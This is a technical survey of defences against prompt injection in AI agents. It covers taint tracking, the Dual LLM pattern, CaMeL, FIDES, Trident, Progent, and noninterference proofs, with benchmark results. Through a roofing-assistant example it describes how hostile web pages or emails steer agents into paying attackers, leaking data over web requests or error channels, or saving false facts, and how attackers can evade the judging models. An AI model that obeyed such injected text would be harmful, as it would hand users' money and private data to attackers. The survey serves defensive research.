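The result in the second row is about what a coin toss would achieve, because an untrusted read followed by a sensitive action looks the same whether or not the read affected the action. NeuroTaint found every flow in which some of the original wording survived, 37 of the 40 that it could detect only by asking about influence, and 75 of the 85 that it had to recognise by meaning. Most of its misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times.

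### Can a model be the tracker?

NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 scenarios, which makes it accurate enough to help an investigator but not to support a guarantee. The scenarios were also fixed in advance and not designed to fool it. An attacker who knew that repeated rewording weakens the signal could ask the agent to reword the text several times.

The test for influence is even more vulnerable to attack. NeuroTaint asks a model to predict what the agent would have done without the page, instead of rerunning the agent, and accepts the model's stated confidence without checking it. The model also receives the original record for comparison, including the hostile page, so the attacker can address the model directly. A page that can persuade an agent to make a payment might also persuade the model that the agent would have paid without reading the page.

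A system can use a model and keep its guarantee if the model's mistakes can't falsely lower a label. RTBAS hides from the agent any passage that its screener overlooks. NeuroTaint lacks this protection because its judge runs after the agent has seen everything, so any real flow the judge misses goes unlabeled. Kairos has partial protection, since its second model can mistakenly release a harmful action, but only one that the fixed policy has held, and never one that the operator has forbidden.

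*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for private data. Ordinary code lists every record that could have influenced a message, and a model then checks the message for paraphrases of those records or coded references to them. The code ensures that no relevant record is left out of the comparison, but the model can still miss a well-disguised secret.

NeuroTaint also works too late to prevent the fraud, because it examines a run after the payment has been made. It would be more useful once the roofing customer had discovered the fraud. They could then trace the payment back to the note and the note back to the page, and look for anything else the assistant had written under that page's influence.

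## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

The roofing assistant loses most of its tools if it is demoted after reading the hostile page. The alternative is to keep the page away from the planner, the model that decides which tools to call. Something still has to read the page, because the user wants the prices on it. Like PerMIT, the designs in this section give that job to a second model and control what it returns to the planner.

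### A planner that handles values by name

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's requests, plans and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows:

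1. The planner requests the latest email, to be stored under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it and tells the planner only that it has done so.
3. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The planner writes "Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen.

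If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model, which has no tools, receives it. The planner must not see the summary either, since hostile text can make the quarantined model repeat the injection in its output. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is one of them and pass it on to the planner.

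Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner undoes the protection. The user also reads what the quarantined model writes, so a hostile email could lead that model to encode private data in its answer and tell the user to paste it into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness in the two-model pattern. The pattern protects the choice of steps (the control flow) but not the values that pass between them (the data flow). Willison (2025) gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address,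 and anyone who can write in the notes can plant a different one. The planner then sends the document to a stranger, even though it never saw an injection.

### CaMeL turns the request into a program

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models but has the planner write a complete program before any tool runs. Suppose the roofing customer supplies the three web addresses and asks the assistant to compare the firms, save the comparison and pay a £500 deposit to the cheapest. The planner might write this:

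```
pages   = [fetch(a) for a in addresses_from_user]
quotes  = search_mail("roof quote")
table   = ask_quarantined("Compare the firms", pages, quotes)
save_note("roofing", table)
account = ask_quarantined("Find the cheapest firm's account", pages, quotes)
pay(account, 500)
```

An interpreter, again ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It accepts only a restricted version of Python so it can follow every value from where it enters to where it is used. Each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. A value made from several others inherits all their sources, and, as with Microsoft's labels, only people who may read all of those values may read the new one. Each mailed quote can be read by the customer and the roofer who sent it, so only the customer may read the comparison, and the assistant can't mail it to any of the roofers.

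Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, a policy is a short Python function that examines the call, its inputs and their records, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Sensible policies would treat the roofing program like this:

| Call | What the policy finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch` | The addresses came from the user | Allowed |
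| `search_mail` | The search words came from the planner, which has seen only the user's request | Allowed |
| `save_note` | Only the user may read the comparison, and only the user reads the folder | Allowed |
| `pay` | The account number came from web pages and mail | Denied, or referred to the user |

Under CaMeL, the hostile page's instruction to send the user's account number in a web address has no effect, because the planner finished the program before the page arrived and the program has no line that does this. Even if the planner had included a request to an address built from the quotes, a policy could block it because the attacker's server is not among the permitted readers.

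Keeping the mail away from the planner also keeps it private from the company that hosts the planner. Willison points out that the quarantined model has the easier task and could be a smaller model running on the user's own computer.

The planner writes the program before seeing any tool's output, so it can't work out the format from the result, as an ordinary agent can. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful, and that CaMeL's original tests had needed the same. A fixed set of tools only has to be described once, but a web page has no fixed format to describe.

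The payment is also refused only on the last line, after the assistant has spent time and money on everything before it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the program before it starts. Their software converts it into a model of all its possible runs and tests that model against rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\bigr)$$

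where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point of every possible run". The roofing program breaks this rule because the recipient's account comes from the quarantined model. The checker would return a description of the offending path, and the planner could try again with a program that takes the account number from the user. The method allows for any number of passes through a loop, including numbers that could never occur, so it will reject some safe programs.

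### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for a defence that doesn't depend on the planner recognising an attack. However, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, the highest token use of any defence in that comparison.

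*Trident* (2026), which introduces a competing system, later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the policies CaMeL's developers had written for the benchmark. CaMeL completed 42.3% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 82.5% and 86.6% for undefended agents. No attack on CaMeL succeeded. The lower figures don't refute the original 77%, because the original tests used different models and small differences in how the tools were documented could greatly affect a planner that can't see what the tools return. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't count on reaching 77%.

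AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after seeing what a tool returns. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this, and each also includes a harmless instruction that the agent must follow, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the models they tried, while an undefended agent running GPT-4o completed 53%.

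CaMeL also let no attacks through on AgentDyn, but this is weak evidence of its security because an agent that did nothing would get the same result. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AutoDojo*, which tested ten defences against its adaptive attacker. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

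### FIDES hides only what would lower the label

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner see each result before choosing the next step, as agents usually do. It uses the integrity and confidentiality labels described earlier and keeps a running label for everything the planner has read. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part of it with that running label. Parts that wouldn't lower the planner's integrity or add a secret go straight into its context. FIDES stores the rest in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

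Under FIDES, the planner might therefore see an email's date and its sender's address, if the mail server verifies both, with names such as `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of the subject and text. Willison's pattern would hide the whole email. FIDES gives the planner more information without changing the planner's label.

The planner can do three things with a variable. It can pass the variable to a tool by name, and the contents keep their own label. It can open the variable with a tool called `inspect`, which puts the text in the planner's context and lowers the planner's label. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and specify the form of the answer in advance, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The software that runs the quarantined model blocks any output that doesn't fit. Costa and colleagues add the form to the answer's label, so a policy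 can distinguish an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit, from an untrusted paragraph, which can carry an injection.

A policy engine then checks every tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the planner's decision and all the action's inputs are trusted.
- Data $a$ may go out through a channel with audience $R$ only if everyone in that audience may read it, so $R \subseteq \text{readers}(a)$.

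An operator can relax the integrity rule for particular inputs. For example, FIDES might require that the decision to send a message and its recipient be trusted, but allow the message's text to be untrusted.

In the roofing example, the planner fetches the three pages and receives three variable names. It searches the mail and sees who sent the quotes but not their contents. It has the quarantined model write the comparison, then saves the result to the notes folder by passing its variable name. A policy for the folder can permit this because nothing untrusted influenced the decision to save. For the deposit, the planner has the quarantined model choose the cheapest firm, with A, B and C as the only possible answers, and reads the answer. That answer is untrusted, but an attacker could put at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits into it, and the operator may accept this for a payment to an account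 that the user supplied. If the planner tries to pay an account number taken from a quote, the policy blocks the call.

However, the attacker owns one of the three firms. A false price on the page is enough to make the quarantined model answer with that firm's letter. The assistant then pays the attacker at the account the user listed, with all the labels correct and without breaking any policy.

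### Three kinds of task

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by how much the planner has to learn from the data. For some tasks, such as forwarding the top three emails to a colleague, it doesn't have to learn anything, because the same calls work whatever the emails contain. Other tasks, such as sending the colleague a summary, need a model to read the data, but that model doesn't have to be the planner. In the remaining tasks, which they call data-dependent, the right calls or answer depend on the data's content. These make up 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. That is more than the 6 that Li and colleagues counted, presumably because a planner can prepare for many data-dependent tasks with a simple "if".

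The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. So the policy checks provided the security, and hiding text from the planner let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies permitted most of the tools anyway and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on those tasks from 41% to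 68%.

The test favoured FIDES in two ways. The attack was a fixed text, and Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. The tested version also left out the restricted answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results give little evidence of how well restricted answers work.

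In the *Trident* retest, FIDES completed 25.8% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 38.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the user could approve blocked calls and approved them all, the figures rose to 50.5% and 84.5%. FIDES can also be expensive. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL and FIDES on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. CaMeL cost $5.40 to run and FIDES cost $76.07.

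### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. A hostile report tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but then marks the agent's context as private. It blocks the comment because the developer has declared that the comment tool accepts only public data. It would also block an attempt to change a file, because the developer has set the file-writing tool to reject untrusted input.

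By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the planner. The developer can switch this off and rely on the policy checks alone, which makes the agent easier to debug and saves the cost of a second model. Microsoft lists four limitations:

- Developers have to label each source of data themselves.
- Once untrusted text is in the planner's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes it.
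- A request for approval names the tool and the label that caused the problem but doesn't explain fully how the label arose.
- The quarantined model answers one question at a time and can't hold a longer exchange.

The release post warned that the framework would treat a tool without a label as trusted and public. Microsoft's current documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public, so if a developer forgets a label, the agent will be too restricted. The "public" default is still risky because if a tool that reads private files has no label, the framework may leak their contents.

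### "Do what this email asks if it is a meeting request"

Both systems work best when the planner can settle the actions without knowing what the untrusted text says. Costa and colleagues discuss a request that comes close to the limit, in which the user wants the assistant to look through three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. FIDES can handle it with a restricted answer:

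1. The planner reads the emails, which arrive as variables.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, with yes or no as the only possible answers, and opens the reply.
3. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. It passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

CaMeL can do the same by putting the last two steps inside an "if". Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule that only trusted data may influence an action. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule, since a single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an injection. The sender still controls whether the event appears and all of its text.

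The user's request could instead be "do what this email asks if it is a meeting request". Either an honest colleague or an attacker could send an email that proposes Friday at three and also asks the user to book a room, forward last year's contract to the other participants and pay £40 towards lunch. The email meets the condition because it is a meeting request. But the user has left the choice of actions to the sender, so the planner can't select the actions until it receives the sender's instructions.

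A restricted answer helps only if someone has drawn up a list of possible actions. If the quarantined model chooses four times from a list of five, the sender can select any of

$$5^4 = 625$$

sequences of actions. None of them includes an action that isn't on the list, which limits the damage, but the assistant also can't do anything useful that nobody thought to list. If forwarding documents is on the list, the contract may go to the wrong people. If the planner reads the email itself, it can do whatever the email asks, and it is back where the undefended assistant started.

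*Trident* makes a similar distinction. When a user makes a request such as "Do what Jane's email says", they specify only where the agent should look, and no policy can always distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's. With no defence, Ma and colleagues' standard injection succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the action to outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in two groups of more specific tasks.

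To measure the effect on defences, *Trident* includes a benchmark called ReplanInject, which places the injection inside text the agent has to read. In 43 of its 45 tasks, that text determines part of the plan. The table shows the results under attack. In the last two rows, the user approves every request.

| | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 |
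|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL's policies caused most of its failures. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, which included runs without an attack, they blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though it contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

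FIDES with approvals has the highest completion rate in the table, 75.2%, largely because it often gives up the separation between the planner and untrusted text. Its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 73% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Sonnet 4.5. Once it had, the user's review was the only remaining check. If the user had refused every request that displayed the attacker's call, no attack would have succeeded against FIDES or Trident. But most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, so an operator should probably expect attack success rates closer to those in the table than to zero.

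Trident's planner never reads untrusted free text. It gets information about the email only through restricted answers, and a monitor counts each answer toward a limit measured in bits. A third model writes the permissions for the task before the email is read, using rules with a blank to be filled in later. One rule allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account $\theta$, if $\theta$ is on the company's list of suppliers. The email can then influence which supplier gets paid but can't introduce a new account. Any call that the rules don't allow needs the user's approval, and some calls are forbidden even with approval.

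The budget provides less protection than it may appear to. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits, and 19 bits are enough to choose among more than 500,000 alternatives. The budgets in the main tests were too large to have any effect, so *Trident* attributes its results to hiding the untrusted text, to the permissions and to the user's review. On the hardest tasks, the 18 where the text decided which actions to take, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model. In the three that told the agent only where to look, 14% to 28% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

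A new roofer is not on any supplier list, so Trident would have to ask the customer about the deposit. Asking seems right, because the assistant can't tell from anything it can read whether the account is genuine.

### What separation adds inside a sandbox

If an agent can write only to its own store, the sandbox already prevents many of the actions that CaMeL and FIDES were built to stop. The assistant has no payment tool and can't change the mailbox, even if an attacker controls it. Separation guards against harmful actions that the sandbox still allows, such as deleting the notes folder or sending the account number to the attacker in a web request. Instructions on the hostile page can no longer cause either action, because the planner hasn't read the page.

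This separation doesn't keep false information out of the notes. The quarantined model has to write the comparison, because only it has read the pages. If a page gives a false account number, the quarantined model will extract it correctly and the planner will save it without looking at it. A false claim that both rivals have lost their licences would reach the notes the same way. The assistant would then have saved false notes while choosing exactly the actions the user wanted. *Trident* acknowledges this limit for its own design, which doesn't judge whether a text is true or stop a misleading summary.

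*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack "judgment manipulation". The attacker shapes data that the agent has to read to reach a decision, so the attack works without the agent mistaking data for a command. The paper's proposed standard is that the agent's decision should depend only on the parts of the data that are relevant to the task. An agent that met this standard would ignore a hidden line saying "rank this firm first", because the line is irrelevant. But whether a roofer has a licence is relevant, so this standard, like the one in Pant and colleagues' theorem, doesn't exclude a false claim to have one.

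The harness also has to treat the notes folder as untrusted the following week, or the planner will read the hidden text then. Trident treats everything that earlier tasks wrote as untrusted. The planner then receives the roofing notes as another sealed value, and can pass the account number to the user with a warning that it came from the web.

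## What the guarantees prove and how they fare under attack

The evidence for defences like these comes from mathematical proofs and tests with simulated attacks. Most of the proofs establish some form of noninterference, the property that changing one class of inputs can't change a protected class of outputs.

### Noninterference for the roofing assistant

Let $S(t,u)$ be everything a system does when it receives trusted input $t$ and untrusted input $u$, and let $\mathrm{Out}_T$ pick out the trusted outputs. The system satisfies noninterference for integrity if

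$$\mathrm{Out}_T(S(t,u)) = \mathrm{Out}_T(S(t,u')) \quad \text{for all } t, u, u'$$

For the roofing assistant, $t$ is the user's request and the operator's instructions, and $u$ is the web pages and mail. We hold the model's random choices fixed between runs so that chance doesn't count as influence. The trusted outputs must then be the same whether the assistant reads the hostile page, an honest page in its place, or any other page the attacker could have written.

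The write-confinement rule alone achieves this for some outputs:

| Output | Can the page change it? |
|---|---|
| The mailbox and files outside the notes folder | No, as long as no other program acts on the notes |
| The notes | Yes |
| The answer to the user | Yes |
| Web requests | Yes, unless the sandbox closes the network |
| The user's bank balance | Yes, if the user pays a bill from the notes |

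The answer in the first row is "no" because the sandbox prevents the assistant from affecting the mailbox at all, even when the user wants it to. It is harder to let the user's request determine an output, such as the text of an email, without letting the page influence it.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove noninterference for a small programming language designed for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made up of functions, which researchers often use to prove facts about larger languages. The new operations handle conversations with a model:

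- `@` sends a value to the model as the next message and turns the reply into data or code that the program can use.
- `fork` runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A program can create a quarantined model by combining `fork` and `clear`, which let it question the model in a fresh conversation and then return to the old one. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. Labels combine as in Denning's scheme, so a reply inherits the labels of both the conversation and the new message.

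Garby and colleagues assume nothing about how the model works except that the same conversation always produces the same reply. Real models' replies are usually partly random, and extending the theorem to cover them is future work.

To state the theorem, write $e_0 \sim_k e_1$ if two programs differ only in parts whose labels may not flow to level $k$. If both programs finish, with results $V_0$ and $V_1$, then

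$$e_0 \sim_k e_1 \;\Rightarrow\; V_0 \sim_k V_1$$

With $k$ set to "trusted", this means that programs differing only in their untrusted data have the same trusted results.

In one example, a user asked an agent to find the sender's address in the latest email and send that person a meeting reminder. The email contained an injection that said the meeting was cancelled and told the agent to send a cancellation. An ordinary tool-calling agent sent the cancellation. A second agent, modelled on CaMeL, wrote a program containing the reminder's subject and text before anything read the email. A quarantined model then extracted the address, and the agent sent the correct reminder.

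The theorem covers every email the attacker might have sent, not only the one in this run. The reminder's subject and text are trusted, so no other email could have changed them in a run that finishes. But the address is untrusted, and a different email could have caused the reminder to go to a stranger.

The calculus is simpler than a real agent in that all its data is in the program from the start, while a real agent's tools fetch data as it runs. The theorem also restricts how programs may test labels, because the outcome of a test can reveal something about the data. One permitted test stops the program if a label is wrong.

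### Runs that never finish

The theorem is "termination-insensitive", meaning that it compares two runs only if both finish. If one email makes the program crash and another doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply to the pair. So an attacker who can't alter a reminder may still be able to prevent it, for example by getting the quarantined model to return something that the next step can't process.

For secrets, people often assumed that this gap leaks at most one bit per run, namely whether the program finished. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, show that a program can leak far more if it produces output along the way. Adapted to a four-digit PIN, their example looks like this:

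```
for i = 0 to 9999:
    send i to a public channel
    if i == PIN: loop forever
```

The last number sent is the PIN. Standard checkers accept such a program because the line that uses the secret doesn't send anything. A crash would work as well as an endless loop. Askarov and colleagues also prove that an attacker can't do much better than counting like this. Finding a PIN takes at most 10,000 messages, but counting through the possible values of a 128-bit key would take far too long.

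The LLMbda theorem covers a program's final results. In the email example, the program puts outgoing mail in a queue and returns the queue at the end. Most agents send mail and fetch pages while they work, so a theorem about them also has to cover what an observer sees before the end. Askarov and colleagues propose a definition that covers this, under which an observer may learn something from the fact that another output appears, but nothing from its content.

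### What the proofs assume

Any theorem of this kind applies only if the initial labels are correct, the monitor observes every action, and the system has no channels outside the mathematical model.

Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to assign labels. Most designs trust whatever the user types, but users paste in text that strangers wrote. Labels can also get lost between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attacker who plants an injection in a database. When one agent passes that text to a second agent that handles email, the second agent's planner reads the injection directly and can leak private data. Proving each agent secure separately doesn't prevent this if the text loses its untrusted label when it passes between them.

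The second assumption is hard to meet for agents that work through a command line, where one command can start many other programs. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to such agents and tested each on 200 attacked cases per model. Neither adaptation measurably reduced the number of successful attacks. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it shows that an approximation of a well-designed defence may not protect as well as the original.

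CaMeL's developers demonstrated in their own system what an unmodelled channel can do. According to Narisetty and colleagues, they built two working leaks and discussed a third:

- **Indirect dependence.** A private value affects what the program visibly does, although the value itself never leaves. If a program fetched a roofer's page once for every £1,000 in the cheapest mailed quote, the roofer could count the requests.
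- **Errors.** An attacker triggers a failure that depends on private data. The hostile page could ask the quarantined model to return a malformed answer if any rival quoted less than £9,000. The program would crash before its next request to the attacker's server, and the attacker would notice the silence.
- **Timing.** An observer learns something from how long a step takes. CaMeL's implementation reduces this leak.

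A termination-insensitive theorem does not rule out leaks through the error channel. All of these leaks can occur even when the policy for each individual tool is correct.

### Endorsement

Strict noninterference would also forbid much of what users want. A customer who has chosen an honest roofer will want to pay the account named in the roofer's quote. But the quote is untrusted and the payment is a trusted output, so under noninterference the quote could never determine the payment. Somebody has to endorse the account number first. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) points out that noninterference no longer holds once a system permits endorsement, so a different property has to limit what an attacker can gain.

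A check before the endorsement limits the attacker's choices. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives the example of a service that keeps new data secret until a certain time. If it relies on the time stated in each request, anyone can get the data early by claiming a later time. A safer service accepts a stated time only after checking that it is in the past. The paper calls the attacker's remaining influence over trusted data "impact". With Trident's supplier list, for example, the attacker can influence only which listed supplier gets the money.

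Cecchetti and colleagues found a subtler problem, which they illustrate with a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits a secret bid. Bob can't read it, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" as his own. If the auctioneer endorses the result as a genuine bid from Bob, he wins by the smallest possible margin. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, is to endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it:

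$$\text{the system endorses } d \text{ from } p \;\Rightarrow\; p \in \text{readers}(d)$$

The hostile roofer could try Bob's trick by advertising a price "£1 below your cheapest quote". If the quarantined model reads this page together with the rivals' quotes of £8,000 and £8,500, it will report the attacker's price as £7,999. That figure depends on two private quotes. The customer and firm A may read one, and the customer and firm B may read the other, so the readers of the result are

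$$\{\text{customer}, A\} \cap \{\text{customer}, B\} = \{\text{customer}\}$$

The attacker isn't among them, so the harness shouldn't endorse £7,999 as the attacker's offer. It could avoid the problem by having the quarantined model read each firm's documents in a separate conversation.

Under a companion rule, robust declassification, an attacker must not be able to influence whether a program releases secrets or which ones it releases, as the requester could by lying about the time. Nonmalleable information flow combines both rules.

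Transparent endorsement stops suppliers from exploiting secrets they can't read, but it doesn't stop them from controlling what gets endorsed. The hostile roofer knows his own account number, so the rule allows the customer to endorse it. Someone still has to check whether the number belongs to the right firm.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a more practical reason to enforce these rules. They prove that in a small programming language with suitable checks, an attacker who can alter untrusted data at any time is no more powerful than one who can act only where the program endorses or releases something. Formally, for every real attacker $A_r$ there is a restricted attacker $A_i$ who produces the same behaviour in program $p$:

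$$\forall A_r\; \exists A_i:\; [\![p \mid A_r]\!] \approx [\![p \mid A_i]\!]$$

A proof checker verified the theorem. Programmers had long assumed that they could focus their security reviews on these points, and the theorem justifies that assumption for programs in that language. If designers could extend the theorem to agents, they would know to focus on the approval requests and the rules for releasing data.

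### Users who approve by habit

An agent's endorser is often the user, who may approve requests out of habit. Theorems about labels don't prevent this. The theorems assume that every approval is correct, so a system can satisfy its theorem even when the user approves a payment to a thief.

Suppose an assistant asks for approval 200 times a month and one request is malicious. A user who approves every request without reading it is right 99.5% of the time and has little reason to change. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of this habit than the high approval rate in Claude Code, because most requests there were presumably harmless.

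A fair test of a defence should therefore count how often it prompts the user for approval, as Narisetty and colleagues recommend. Two systems with the same proven guarantee can protect users very differently if one prompts them twice a month and the other does so before every payment, email and note.

### Testing Progent

Progent relies less on proofs and checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can change them during the task, but ordinary code enforces them. The Progent paper reports success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for attacks on that model, in tests where a simulated user approved changes automatically.

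Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test in June 2026, using Qwen2.5-7B, the small model from their experiment on reading tasks, both as the agent and to write the rules. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and then one of their own, which presented the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the model to permit it. The table gives averages over three runs.

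| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Attack success, average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| **User tasks completed, average** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

Progent prevented most of the attacks, but the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks varied widely. In banking, the agent completed 31.9% of its tasks with or without Progent. In the workspace tasks, where no attacks succeeded even without Progent, completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5%.

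The adapted attack's lower success rate doesn't show that Progent is stronger against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction sound harmless made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried only one template on one weak model, with the same small set of tasks as before. They also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because their company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on this type of defence. They call the result preliminary and acknowledge that an attack using only permitted actions might still succeed.

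### Stronger tests since then

Two later studies tested Progent and CaMeL much harder. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, their attacker that rewrites its injections. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that corrupt the user's own task without adding a new one, a case that Narisetty and colleagues had left open. The table gives the range across five models for the first study and the average of five models for the second.

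| Test | Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten injections | None | 1.8–52.4% | 63.2–89.5% |
| | Progent | 0.5–7.7% | 57.9–78.9% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0–1.8% | 26.3–52.6% |
| Corrupted tasks | None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| | Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| | CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| | DRIFT's text filter | 6.6% | 98.0% |

Progent did well against the rewritten injections. On GPT-4o-mini, the model on which attacks succeeded most often, 7.7% of them succeeded. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every standard attack on that model, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. In one of them, the attacker rewrote a command to send money as an ordinary-looking bill with new payment details.

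Ma and colleagues' figures are probably somewhat low. They counted only newly written injections, but a real attacker would use the standard attack where it worked better. They also developed the injections against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test. On the harder AgentDyn tasks, 12.7% of the rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past Progent, and the agent completed only 6.7% of its ordinary tasks.

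In one of the corrupted tasks, however, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists the correct refund as $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer, it calls the right tool for the right customer but enters the wrong amount. Progent has little basis for blocking this call, because the task requires a refund and the agent has to look up the amount as it works. Progent blocked only 8 of 116 such calls in a closer analysis of two of the models.

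DRIFT's filter, which uses a language model to remove suspicious text, did better than Progent here, but its effectiveness depended on how the attacker argued. Plain demands for a specific refund succeeded 2.4% of the time. False statements about the current facts, such as "The authorized refund total is $1,074.99", don't look like instructions, and they succeeded 12.1% of the time. CaMeL let through fewer attacks because it required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, but the agent completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

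Zhang and colleagues suggest asking which source has the authority to decide each point. The hostile roofer's page is a reasonable source for his own prices, but not for whether his rivals have licences. A single "untrusted" label doesn't distinguish between the two claims. If the harness accepted licence information only from an official register, the page could no longer disqualify the honest firms. It could still exaggerate the quality of the roofer's work. Zhang and colleagues would count that as misinformation, because he is the natural source for claims about his own firm.

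### Weighing proofs against tests

A proof covers every attack its mathematical model allows, including wordings nobody has thought of. Tests are limited to the attacks someone tried, but they run on working software, with whatever bugs and wrong labels it has.

Tests give weak assurance about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success:

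$$0.999^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 2{,}995$$

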